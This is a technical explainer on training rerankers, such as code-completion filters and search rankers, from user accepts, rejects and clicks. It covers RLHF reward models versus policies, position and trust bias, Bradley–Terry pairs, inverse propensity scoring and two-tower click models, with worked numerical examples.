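# Training a reranker on user acceptance and rejection with reinforcement learning from human feedback

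## What a reranker does and how user feedback can train it

A reranker is a model that reorders or filters a short list of candidates from an earlier stage of a system. The candidates may be web pages, products, chatbot replies or pieces of code. The reranker's scoring function gives each candidate, or a whole list, a number. The system sorts by that number and shows the user the top few. Engineers have traditionally fitted the scoring function to relevance labels, which are grades that annotators give to candidates in advance. They can also train it on users' behavior, since users accept some of what they see and reject or ignore the rest. One way to do this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique best known for its use in training ChatGPT.

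### The pipeline

Ranking happens in stages because careful comparison takes a lot of computation. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version for search. A retriever turns the query and each document into separate vectors, and the dot product of the query vector and a document vector measures how well they match. The document vectors don't depend on the query, so the system can compute them ahead of time and then quickly search a huge collection for the K best matches. The comparison is coarse, though, because a single dot product has to capture everything about how well the query and document fit.

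The reranker takes the query and document as a single input. Its score is r(q, d) = w · Enc(q, d), where Enc is a neural network and w is a set of learned weights that turns the network's output into one number. This is slower but more accurate than the first search, so the system runs it only on the K documents that search returns and keeps the best k. *Optimizing RAG Rerankers with LLM Feedback via Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports question-answering experiments in which a word-matching formula fetches 100 passages and the reranker keeps three or five.

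In a code editor, a language model generates the candidates instead of a retriever. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at JetBrains, which makes programming tools. A filter scores each generated suggestion and may hide it. Before JetBrains added its new models, about 31% of generation requests led to a suggestion on the screen, and developers accepted about 31% of the suggestions they saw, so about one request in ten ended in an accepted suggestion.

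A small invented case makes the parts concrete. A developer has typed the first line of a Python function that should return the average of a list of numbers. The language model writes three completions:

- A is one line, the sum divided by the length. It crashes on an empty list.
- B is four lines and checks for an empty list first.
- C is one line that calls a library's averaging function, which the file has not imported.

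The editor can show only one suggestion, in grey text. The reranker's scores determine which of the three appears, if any. The developer can then press Tab to accept it, press Escape to reject it, or keep typing.

### Scoring one candidate, a pair or a whole list

*The Evolution of Reranking Models in Information Retrieval* (Pandit, Mahendru and colleagues, 2025) sorts ranking methods into pointwise, pairwise and listwise. *InsertRank* (2025) describes these methods by their inputs and outputs. Given a query q and candidates A, B and C, a pointwise model computes f(q, A), a score for A alone, and the system sorts the candidates by score. A pairwise model computes f(q, A, B), which should be positive when A belongs above B. A listwise model takes q, A, B and C at once and returns an order, say B, A, C. Ranking ten candidates takes ten pointwise evaluations, up to 45 pairwise comparisons, or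 a single listwise pass. When the listwise model is a language model with limited room for text, some systems have to slide a window along the list and merge the partial orders.

The terms pointwise, pairwise and listwise also describe training, and a model's training method can differ from its scoring method. Pandit and colleagues define a pointwise method by what enters its loss function, the quantity that training reduces. But a model that scores one candidate at a time can also learn from pairs, using a loss that falls as the preferred candidate's score rises relative to the other's. This matters for user feedback, which may arrive as a choice between options even when the deployed model scores each option separately.

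The usual measure of a ranking is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG. It rewards a ranker for placing high-graded items near the top. The version in *Hedonic Neurons* (2025), a study of the internals of language models, is

$$\mathrm{DCG@}k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{2^{rel_i}-1}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \mathrm{nDCG@}k = \frac{\mathrm{DCG@}k}{\mathrm{IDCG@}k}$$

where rel_i is the grade of the item in position i and IDCG is the DCG of the best possible order. A perfect ranking scores 1.

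Suppose an expert gives B a grade of 2, A a grade of 1 and C a grade of 0. The gains are then 3, 1 and 0, and the divisors for the three positions are 1, 1.585 and 2. The order A, B, C scores 1/1 + 3/1.585 + 0/2 = 2.89. The best order, B, A, C, scores 3/1 + 1/1.585 + 0/2 = 3.63, so nDCG@3 for the first ranking is 2.89/3.63, or 0.80. But the cut-off k should match the number of suggestions the user sees. The editor shows only one, and nDCG@1 for the same ranking is 1/3, or 0.33.

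### Training on fixed labels

Annotators usually grade a large set of query–document pairs once, and training adjusts the scoring function until its order agrees with the grades. Gradient-based training can't optimize nDCG directly, because nDCG changes only when two items swap places and gives no gradient in between. LambdaRank addresses this by weighting each pair of items by how much nDCG would change if they swapped. In the example, swapping A and B raises nDCG@3 by 0.20, and training pushes their scores apart in proportion to that gain.

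Oosterhuis (2020), in *Learning from User Interactions with Rankings*, lists several problems with using expert labels. They are expensive and take a long time to collect. Showing annotators private material, such as email, can be unethical. For personal recommendations, there may be no expert able to judge relevance. What people find relevant also changes over time, so the labels become outdated. Finally, annotators often disagree with actual users.

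The cost of relevance labels used to be the first complaint about them, but it is much less of a problem now that language models can do the labeling. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, compared sources of labels at Microsoft's search engine Bing. Employees were 24% more accurate than typical crowd workers but cost eight times as much. GPT-4 was 28% more accurate than the crowd workers, at a twentieth of the cost. Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?*, used an open model to label about 2.6 million query–document pairs on eight GPUs. Labeling took 52 hours when the model received one pair at a time, and under eight hours when it received each query's whole result list at once.

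The mismatch between labellers and users is harder to fix by buying more labels. Thomas and colleagues describe a person who types a query to reach one particular website. A labeller who misses that intention gives the site no credit, and more labels from the same pool of workers repeat the error. Bing's team avoided this problem with its machine labels by choosing the model and instructions based on how well they matched careful feedback from real searchers, which had grown to about 2.5 million pairs of preferred and non-preferred results.

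Yu and colleagues compared rankers trained on clicks with rankers trained on machine labels, using one public and one industrial set of search logs. The click-trained rankers did better on frequent queries, while the label-trained rankers did better on moderately frequent and rare ones. They attribute this to clicks partly reflecting a page's quality and authority, while labels mostly reflect whether its text matches the query. Clicks are also sparse on rare queries. Training on both sources improved results at every query frequency. In search, feedback therefore seems to complement labels rather than replace them, and to be most valuable where it is plentiful.

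Context is another difficulty, and may be the largest one in a code editor. A label for completion B describes a piece of text, but whether the developer wants B also depends on what they are doing when it appears. Someone typing quickly towards a settled plan may find any suggestion distracting. The JetBrains filter therefore uses hundreds of recorded features, including typing speed. An annotator who reads the snippet a week later doesn't have this information, whereas an accept or reject comes from the developer who was writing the code at the time.

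User feedback has its own problems. Oosterhuis notes that collecting it means tracking people, who may not consent, and that clicks are noisy. Clicks also depend on factors other than preference. For example, position bias makes users more likely to look at, and so accept, items higher in the list.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard recipe in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions, using examples of good answers. Next, they collect human preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. Finally, the language model answers a range of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable.

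The usual reward model rests on a simple assumption about choice. The probability that a person prefers one answer to another is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A lead of one point thus predicts a 73% chance of winning the comparison. The final step then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

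Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, and π is the policy, meaning the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. The second term is the KL penalty, which grows as those probabilities move away from those of a reference model π_ref, usually the model from the first step. β sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, training could push the model toward any answer that the reward model overrates.

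The recipe carries over to ranking with some changes. Training starts from an existing ranker, quite possibly one that learned from labels. The feedback comes from users as they work, whereas the classic recipe relies on people hired to compare answers. Lambert points out that consumer products already collect such feedback. Chat services offer thumbs up and down, and image generators show several pictures and record which one the user picks. Picking a picture compares it with the others, but a developer who accepts suggestion A in the code editor judges only A, without seeing B.

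### Reward model or policy

A reranker can hold either of two places in this scheme, and discussions of "RLHF for rerankers" often blur them.

The reranker can be the reward model. Its score then predicts whether the user will accept a candidate, and the system shows the candidate with the highest score. For the three completions, the predicted chances of acceptance might be 0.40 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.10 for C, so the editor shows A. A chatbot can likewise draft n answers and show the one its reward model scores highest, a procedure called best-of-n. Jin and colleagues note that this has the same structure as a search engine that retrieves and then reranks. Lambert stresses that best-of-n leaves the model that writes the answers unchanged. The JetBrains filter is of this kind. It is an ordinary classifier trained on user feedback without reinforcement learning, with accepted suggestions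 as positive examples and ignored or dismissed ones as negative examples.

A reranker's scorer can also be used to train another model. In one experiment, *Re³Rank* (2026) trained a scorer, froze it, and used its output as the reward for the language model that writes the reasoning it scores. The scorer had learned only from that model's original writing, so it relied on features of the model's style, which becomes a weakness once training starts to change that style.

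Alternatively, the reranker can be the policy, and feedback then reinforces its choices. Wu and colleagues show how to turn scores into choices with softmax, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities of showing them are 67%, 24% and 9%. Suppose the system draws B and the developer accepts it. The update makes B more probable in similar situations, whereas a rejection would have made it less probable. To show more than one candidate, the system repeats the draw among the remaining candidates.

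The numbers mean different things in the two roles. Adding five to all three of the policy's scores doesn't change its probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A predicted acceptance must be accurate in absolute terms if the editor hides every suggestion below, say, 0.25. The two roles also produce different data. A system that always shows the top prediction gets no new feedback on B while A's prediction is higher, whereas the policy shows B about a quarter of the time, which leads to fewer acceptances if B is worse.

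Code completion has live examples of the policy role. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a model in the code editor Cursor that handles over 400 million requests a day. The model shows its prediction only when its confidence is high enough, and it learns by reinforcement from what users accept and reject. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar loop without a reward model. Pressing Tab counts as an accept, ten seconds without Tab or any other edit counts as a reject, and these accepts and rejects are the reward. Both models write their suggestions, so neither is strictly a reranker, though Cursor's choice of whether to show a suggestion is a filtering decision.

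Many recent "RL rerankers" are also policies, but their rewards don't come from users. *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Wei, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes rewards based on relevance labels, ranking metrics or a language model's judgement. Wu and colleagues reward their reranker when a language model that reads the chosen passages gives the known correct answer. These systems share an algorithm with RLHF, but without user feedback their results cannot establish whether acceptance is a good training signal for a reranker.

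## What an accept, a reject or no response reveals

Training on user feedback starts with a log of what the system showed and what the user did next. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes the log for GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool. Each entry records the time, the action (shown, accepted or rejected), the suggestion, and the prompt (the part of the developer's code that Copilot passed to its language model). Two weeks of these logs from 535 programmers at Microsoft contained 168,807 shown suggestions and 33,523 accepts.

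Search logs also record where each item appeared. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (2024) describes a log of more than 1.2 billion sessions from the Chinese search engine Baidu. It records the queries and each result's title, abstract, rank, type and height on the page. It also records which results users clicked or skipped and how long they stayed on a page.

A reranker's log should also list the candidates it considered but didn't show. Feedback on the completion that was shown doesn't cover those that weren't, but engineers would at least know they were available. Ordinary logs don't record whether the user looked at an item or what they thought of it, so engineers have to infer both from the user's actions.

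### Signals from clear to ambiguous

The table lists common signals, roughly from the clearest to the most ambiguous.

| Signal | Usual reading | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | The user judged the answer | The user is reacting to the product as a whole |
| Pressing Tab on a code suggestion | The developer wants the code | They want to see it in place before deciding |
| Clicking a search result | The result looked relevant | It was at the top |
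| Copying a chatbot's answer | The user has a use for it | They want to show a colleague the mistake in it |
| Asking for a new answer | The first one fell short | They want two versions to compare |
| Typing on past a suggestion | The suggestion was wrong | They never looked at it |
| Silence | The answer was no use | They read it, were satisfied and left |

The clearest signals tend to be scarce. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez et al., 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of chatbot users give a thumbs up or down. It adds that clicks, the main signal for search engines, are very rare in chat because answers contain few links and users seldom follow them.

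The user's next message can supply some of the missing information. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) sorts developers' messages to a coding assistant by what they imply about the previous answer. Thanks or a smooth move to the next step counts as satisfaction. A correction, a complaint or a new error caused by the assistant's code counts as dissatisfaction. The scheme labels messages that fit neither description "cannot judge".

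### Position and trust

The standard account of position bias is the position-based model, which Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, write as

$$P(\text{click}\mid q,d,k)=P(\text{examined}\mid k)\times P(\text{relevant}\mid q,d)$$

where q is the query, d the document and k its rank. The user clicks only if they examine the result and find it relevant. The model assumes that examination depends only on the rank and relevance only on the query and document.

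A less relevant page can get more clicks because it ranks higher. Suppose that searchers examine the top result 90% of the time and the fourth result 30% of the time. If the top page has a 0.3 chance of being relevant and the fourth has a 0.6 chance, their click rates are 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% and 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%. Vardasbi and colleagues distinguish this position bias from noise, such as a stray click on a useless page. Noise averages out over many searches, but these two pages would still have click rates of 27% and 18% after a million searches.

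The click rates alone don't reveal the cause, either. If searchers examined both ranks 90% of the time, relevance values of 0.3 and 0.2 would produce the same figures, and the top page would be the better one. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) proves that a type of click model popular in industry can separate position from relevance only if the same documents, or documents with similar features, appear at different ranks. If a ranker always gives the same order, even a huge click log may therefore be insufficient to separate the two.

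Position bias hides good results low in the list. Trust bias has a different effect, which is to add clicks to poor results near the top, because users assume that the system ranked them highly for a reason. Earlier correction methods usually treated every clicked document as relevant. Agarwal, Li and Bendersky (2019), in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, dropped that assumption and let the rate of mistaken clicks vary by position. In the notation of Vardasbi and colleagues, the model becomes

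$$P(\text{click}\mid q,d,k)=\theta_k\left[\epsilon_k^{+}\gamma+\epsilon_k^{-}(1-\gamma)\right]$$

Here θ_k is the chance that the user examines rank k, and γ is the chance that the document is relevant. A user who examines the document judges it relevant with probability ε⁺ if it is relevant and ε⁻ if it isn't. Suppose that users who examine the top page always recognise a relevant one, but mistake an irrelevant one for relevant 40% of the time. The page's click rate rises from 27% to 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 52%, and nearly half of its clicks are mistakes.

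The same formula covers results that the user cannot see. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that their click probability is zero, regardless of their merit. A lack of clicks on these results is therefore not evidence against them.

Joachims, Granka and colleagues found evidence that clicks are biased in *Evaluating the accuracy of implicit feedback from clicks and query reformulations*, which tracked searchers' eye movements and compared their clicks with manual relevance judgements. They concluded that clicks are informative but hard to interpret as absolute judgements, so they used them to infer relative preferences. If someone looks at the second result, passes over it and clicks the third, they probably preferred the third, but the click doesn't establish that it was good.

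### Why a reject is harder to read than an accept

Developers accept a suggestion deliberately but can often reject one without deciding to. Copilot logs a reject when the developer types something that differs from the suggestion. Suppose the editor shows completion B, with its check for an empty list, when the developer is halfway through typing a return statement. They finish the line without reading it, and Copilot logs a reject for code they might have preferred to their own.

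JetBrains distinguishes rejected completions from ignored ones in its measurements but not in its training data. De Moor and colleagues count a completion as cancelled only if the developer presses Escape, clicks the mouse or moves the text cursor, because these acts are more likely to reflect frustration than continuing to type. The filter still trains on ignored completions as negatives, so it can learn to hide suggestions that developers merely failed to notice.

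Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that even a considered reject doesn't mean the suggestion was worthless. A developer might see the empty-list check in B, realise they need one, and write it their own way.

### Liking an item and acting on it

Chatbots have the same difficulty with silence. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, express it as

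$$Y = Y^{*}\times T$$

Y is the feedback in the log, such as whether the user copied the answer. Y* is whether they liked it. T is whether they were in a position to give feedback, or roughly, whether they would have copied an answer that they liked. All three are 0 or 1, so a copy appears only when Y* and T are both 1. This gives four groups:

| Liked it (Y*) | Would act (T) | Copied (Y) | Example |
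|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | A student likes an explanation and pastes it into their notes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | The student wants something for their notes, but finds the explanation poor |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Someone enjoys a conversation about a film and has no reason to copy it |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Someone finds the conversation dull, but wouldn't have copied it anyway |

Only the top row is identifiable from the log. The other three all appear as "no copy", so a system that treats "no copy" as a dislike will penalise the film conversation the user enjoyed.

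No response is stronger evidence of dislike when satisfied users usually act. Suppose users like 60% of both factual answers and conversational replies, and never copy one they dislike. If they copy 80% of the factual answers they like, an uncopied answer has only a 23% chance of being one they liked (0.12 out of 0.52), which makes the lack of a copy fairly strong evidence of dislike. If they copy only 5% of the conversational replies they like, an uncopied reply still has a 59% chance, so the lack of a copy is almost no evidence.

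Like the position-based model, this formula multiplies a person's opinion by the chance that it becomes visible. But a searcher who never examined a result has no opinion of it, while a satisfied chatbot user who gives no feedback may have read every word. Wang and colleagues' training method, ImplicitRM, estimates separately whether users like a response and whether they act on that opinion. They tested it on datasets with explicit ratings, which they used to simulate who would give feedback, so the experiments don't establish how often real users stay silent. The formula also assumes that every copy means approval, though Wang and colleagues name accidental clicks as an exception for later work.

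### The developer's state of mind

An earlier experiment, *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022; not the 2025 paper of the same name), examined what developers are doing when they accept or reject suggestions. In it, 21 programmers spent up to 20 minutes on a coding task with Copilot. Immediately afterwards, each watched a recording of their session and labelled what they had been doing between one logged event and the next, choosing from 12 states such as checking a suggestion, writing new code or looking up documentation. The sessions included 1,096 suggestions, and the programmers accepted about a third of those they saw.

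Acceptance varied with what programmers were doing. They accepted 80% of suggestions while they were checking them, 12% while they were thinking about other code to write, and 7% while they were writing new code. While they were writing a prompt, such as a comment describing the code they wanted, they accepted only 11%. Yet 81% of their 59 attempts at prompting ended with an accepted suggestion, so many of the earlier rejects may mean only that the programmer hadn't finished writing the prompt.

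Mozannar and colleagues (2024) used these labels to predict acceptance, testing each time on a programmer left out of training. The model was right 61.9% of the time without the programmer's state of mind and 83.6% of the time with it. Since programmers rejected about two-thirds of suggestions, predicting a reject every time would have done slightly better than the model without state of mind. In this small sample, the code and the suggestion predicted acceptance poorly without some knowledge of what the programmer was doing.

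The size of the improvement is partly due to how the data was labelled. Participants chose the labels afterwards, and were told to label an interval as writing if they checked a suggestion and then typed new code. But typing new code also triggers a reject. Another state, "deferring thought", applies when a programmer accepts a suggestion and plans to check it later, so it almost always comes with an accept (98%). The programmer's state just before a suggestion appeared is a fairer test, and it shows a smaller but still large difference. Programmers accepted 58% of suggestions if they had been waiting for one, 31% if they had been writing new code and 22% if they had been writing a prompt. Acceptance therefore depends partly on the programmer's state, and a reranker that ignores that state will attribute its effects to the code.

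Programmers also sometimes accept a suggestion and defer checking it, so an accept may not mean they approve of the code. Some pressed Tab to see the code with syntax highlighting, or to find out what Copilot would suggest next. They later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted this way, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. The time before an accept also leaves out any checking done afterwards. For deferred suggestions it averaged about 3 seconds, but the average rose to 15 seconds once the researchers included that later checking. Mozannar and colleagues recommend measuring how much accepted code survives after a set period, such as ten minutes.

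### Mouse movements and gaze

A deployed system can record behavior that reflects attention, though it can't ask users to label their state of mind. Chang and colleagues collected 1,336 questions from 59 paid online workers, who chose unfamiliar topics and asked chatbots about them. For 695 of the questions, workers saw two answers side by side and stated which they preferred. The website recorded the mouse's position about ten times a second and used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking.

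The researchers then tried to predict the preferences. Models given only the question and the two answers were right about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A simpler model that used data on reading behavior reached 61% with gaze alone, 63% with the mouse alone and 64% with both. The most useful features included how long the worker spent on each answer and how far they read. But the researchers had used all the data, including the test pairs, to pick the 50 best features. Without that selection, accuracy was 61%, so a fair estimate of the gain over the text-only models is about six percentage points.

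Mouse data was informative partly because long answers overflowed their boxes, so workers had to move the mouse to the box to scroll. On short answers, the mouse and gaze were only weakly correlated, and the model relied more on gaze. A code editor that shows a one-line suggestion may therefore gain little from mouse data.

Chang and colleagues also used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models, and had another model score the results out of 10. Training on predictions from text raised the average score by 0.12, and training on predictions from the mouse without gaze raised it by 0.35. The workers' own stated preferences raised it by only 0.11. The researchers attribute this to the predictions, unlike the stated preferences, coming with a confidence level, which let training emphasise the clearest cases. The 0.35 gain therefore reflects the training method as well as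 the value of mouse data.

The paid workers had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic and rate every answer, so they probably read more carefully than ordinary users. The researchers also warn that their results could encourage companies to track people without consent. A model that needs mouse movements as input can't rerank candidates that nobody has read yet. It could still help interpret the log, for instance by separating developers who read a suggestion and rejected it from those who kept typing without reading it.

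## Fitting a score to biased feedback

The simplest way to train a scoring function on user feedback is to label every accept 1 and everything else 0, then fit a model that predicts the labels. The usual loss is binary cross-entropy. If the model gives a candidate a probability s of acceptance and the label turns out to be y, the loss is

$$-\left[\,y\log s+(1-y)\log(1-s)\,\right]$$

When the user accepts, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a prediction of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. Over many showings of the same candidate, the loss is lowest when s equals the fraction of showings in which the user accepted.

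Cross-entropy therefore estimates an acceptance rate under the conditions in which the log was collected. This is the right quantity for a code-completion filter, provided suggestions continue to be shown in the same way. It is a poor measure of merit if some candidates got less attention than others. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (Saito, Yaginuma et al., 2019) derives the error for recommender systems, assuming that a click requires both exposure to the item and relevance, as in the position-based model. The fitted score is then the product of the two probabilities. An item that is relevant to 40% of users but seen by only a quarter of them gets a score of 0.1, and collecting more clicks doesn't change this.

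One common correction gives every click an extra weight c, on the grounds that clicks are more informative than non-clicks. Saito and colleagues prove that this removes the bias only if c is 1 and every user sees every item, and under those conditions the feedback is already unbiased. Another correction gives more weight to items that users probably saw, but popular items then dominate training and predictions for rare items get worse.

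### Choices between two candidates

If a system shows two candidates side by side and the user takes one, both presumably had a chance. The standard way to learn from such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, the same σ(r₁ − r₂) rule that RLHF reward models use. The loss for one choice is

$$-\log\sigma(s_{\text{chosen}}-s_{\text{other}})$$

Suppose completion A has a score of 1 and B a score of 0, and the developer picks B. The model assigned that choice a probability of 27%, so the loss is 1.31, and training pushes B's score up and A's down. If B's score had already been one point higher than A's, the loss would have been 0.31 and the push would have been about a third as strong.

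The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the user considered both candidates. It also assumes that one score per candidate explains every comparison, so it can't represent a developer who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. As with softmax, only differences between scores matter, so *OpenDeepThink* (2026), which uses the model to rank candidate solutions to a problem, adds a small penalty to fix the overall level. The scores can therefore order suggestions, but they don't show whether the best one is good enough to display. A developer who ignores both suggestions contributes no comparison.

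*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected choices of this kind from working programmers. Its editor extension shows two completions from different language models, one above the other. The developer presses Tab for the top one or Shift+Tab for the bottom one, or keeps typing. In three months, 1,642 users made 11,604 choices, about one for every 390 suggestions served. The researchers used the choices to compare language models, giving each model one score, whereas a reranker scores each candidate.

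Copilot Arena puts the two completions in random order so that neither model gains from being on top, but developers who take the top completion without reading the other still narrow the measured gap between the models. Suppose 40% of developers do this and the rest prefer B to A 80% of the time. B then wins 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 68% of the comparisons, and its lead on the Bradley–Terry scale shrinks from 1.39 points to 0.75. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reuses these logs and keeps only the records in which the developer accepted the second completion, since those developers had probably looked at both. In the invented example, this filter discards 70% of the records, and B wins 80% of those that remain, which reflects all developers' preferences if the hasty ones share the others' tastes.

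Most logs contain no side-by-side choices, so engineers have to construct pairs from clicks and skips. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) points out that the clicked result in these pairs always sits below the skipped one. Every inferred preference therefore contradicts the order on the page, and a ranker trained on these preferences tends to reverse that order.

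Even sound pairs aren't always the better format. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) compared Bradley–Terry reward models with ordinary classifiers by using each to choose the best of 500 answers. The classifiers generally chose better.

### Inverse propensity scoring

Joachims and colleagues correct for position by giving more weight to clicks in positions where users seldom look. The method, inverse propensity scoring, divides each click by its propensity, here the probability p that the user examined the result.

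The derivation takes only a few steps. Let r be 1 if a result is relevant to this user and 0 if it isn't, and let o be 1 if the user examines it. Under the position-based model, without mistaken clicks, the click is c = o × r. The log contains c but not r. Since o is 1 with probability p, the average value of c/p is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{c}{p}\right]=p\cdot\frac{r}{p}+(1-p)\cdot 0=r$$

A single value of c/p is a poor estimate of r because it is either zero or too large, but its errors average to zero, which is what "unbiased" means.

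The same step works for a whole ranking. Suppose engineers want to judge a new ranker S by adding up the positions at which it places the relevant results, where a low total is good. They can estimate that total from clicks on the old ranker's pages:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{d\,:\,c_d=1}\frac{\mathrm{rank}(d\mid S)}{p_d}\right]=\sum_{d}\mathrm{rank}(d\mid S)\;\frac{p_d\,r_d}{p_d}=\sum_{d}\mathrm{rank}(d\mid S)\;r_d$$

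Here p_d depends on where the old ranker put document d. The sum on the left includes only clicked results, so there is no need to interpret missing clicks. The proof works only if p_d is above zero for every relevant result, because no weight can recover users' opinion of a result they never saw.

To estimate a document's relevance, engineers divide its clicks at each rank by that rank's propensity, add the results, and divide the sum by the number of times the system showed the document. The following example compares two documents, each shown 100 times at a fixed rank.

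| | Document 1 | Document 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the user examines it | 1 | 0.25 |
| Clicks | 20 | 10 |
| Click rate | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Clicks divided by propensity | 20 | 40 |
| Estimated relevance | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Standard error of the estimate | 0.04 | 0.12 |

The naive method ranks Document 1 higher. The correction reverses the order, because only about 25 people looked at Document 2 and ten of them clicked.

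### The cost of small propensities

The correction increases the variance of the estimates. In the last row of the table, one extra click moves the first estimate by 0.01 and the second by 0.04. For a document of relevance γ shown N times with propensity p, the variance of the estimate is γ(1 − pγ)/(Np), which grows roughly in proportion to 1/p. With a propensity of 0.01, a document of relevance 0.4 would get no clicks in 100 showings about two-thirds of the time, for an estimate of zero. One click would give an estimate of 1, and two would give 2, an impossible value.

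Cross-entropy has a similar problem. Replacing the label y with c/p turns a click at p = 0.25 into a label of 4, so the loss for that click becomes −4 log s + 3 log(1 − s), which falls without limit as s approaches 1. The loss is still correct on average over all possible logs, but engineers train on only one log, and a flexible model can keep lowering its loss there by predicting near-certain acceptance for every item clicked in a position with low p.

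The usual remedy is clipping, which raises any propensity below a threshold to that threshold. In the example, clipping at 0.5 halves the standard error for Document 2 to 0.06 but lowers its estimate to 0.20, the same as Document 1's. Clipping at 1 is equivalent to the naive method. *Unbiased Pairwise Learning from Implicit Feedback for Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that the standard way of controlling variance in corrected pairwise losses also introduces bias.

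Joachims and colleagues measured the trade-off on simulated clicks, using human relevance ratings as ground truth. About a third of the simulated clicks were mistakes. With little data, the naive ranker outperformed the corrected one, and clipping helped. As the data grew, the naive ranker hardly improved, while the corrected ranker approached the performance of one trained on the full ratings.

### Where the propensities come from

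A search engine can estimate propensities by occasionally swapping the top result with the result at rank k. If the usual top result gets clicks on 30% of searches at rank 1 and 12% at rank k, users are 0.12/0.30 = 0.4 times as likely to examine rank k as rank 1. These ratios are enough, because multiplying every propensity by the same constant doesn't change which ranker looks best.

Joachims and colleagues ran such swaps for a week on a live search engine for scientific articles and trained on 21 days of clicks. They then compared rankers by interleaving, which mixes the results of two rankers on one page and counts which ranker's results get more clicks. The corrected ranker beat the naive one on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102. It beat the hand-tuned production ranker on 87 queries, lost on 48 and tied on 83. The training log had only about 7,000 clicks, so the correction helped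 on this site even without a huge dataset.

Underestimating a propensity matters more than overestimating it. If the true value for Document 2 is 0.25 but engineers use 0.5, they estimate a relevance of 0.20, which is no worse than ignoring the bias. If they use 0.125, they estimate 0.80. In the simulations, too, overestimating small propensities still improved on the naive method, while underestimating them could do harm.

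Joachims and colleagues also prove that, given enough data, mistaken clicks don't change which ranker scores best if the rate of mistakes is the same at every rank. Trust bias breaks that condition, since users accept more irrelevant results near the top.

Searchers often find what they need and leave without clicking other relevant results they examined. This breaks another assumption, that position alone explains why a relevant result got no click. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) found that only 1.2% of Baidu searches with any clicks had more than two. In its test on Baidu's logs, weighting by position did no better than the naive method.

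### Learning position and relevance together

Swapping results makes some pages worse for users, and many companies prefer to estimate position effects from ordinary logs. The two-tower model does this with two neural networks, called towers. One tower receives the features of the query and document, and the other receives the position, sometimes with other details of the display such as the device. Their outputs add up to a click prediction:

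$$P(\text{click}\mid q,d,k)=\sigma(\theta_k+\gamma_{q,d})$$

Here θ and γ are contributions to the log-odds of a click, so they can take any value, unlike the probabilities in the position-based model. Training fits both towers to the click log with cross-entropy. When the system goes live, it drops the position tower and ranks by γ alone.

Hager and colleagues show why the fit fails if documents never change rank. Take the two pages from the discussion of position bias, with click rates of 27% at rank 1 and 18% at rank 4. In log-odds, those rates are −1 and −1.5, and these two explanations fit equally well:

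| | θ₁ | θ₄ | γ, top page | γ, fourth page | Better page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position matters a lot | 0 | −2 | −1 | 0.5 | The fourth |
| Position doesn't matter | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1.5 | The top |

If no document ever changes rank, one can add any number Δ_k to θ_k and subtract it from the γ of every document at rank k without changing any prediction. Δ_k can differ between ranks, so the relevance scores of documents at different ranks are not comparable.

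Swapping the top page into rank 4 on some searches can distinguish the two explanations. The first predicts clicks on 5% of those searches and the second predicts 27%. The page has the same γ at both ranks, so Δ₁ must equal Δ₄. *Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) treats ranks as points on a graph and draws a line between two ranks if some document has appeared at both for the same query. Relevance is recoverable if the lines connect all the ranks, directly or through other ranks. Swaps between ranks 1 and 2 and between 2 and 3 are therefore enough to compare ranks 1 and 3. But if documents never move between the first and second pages of results, the relevance estimates for the two pages remain on separate scales.

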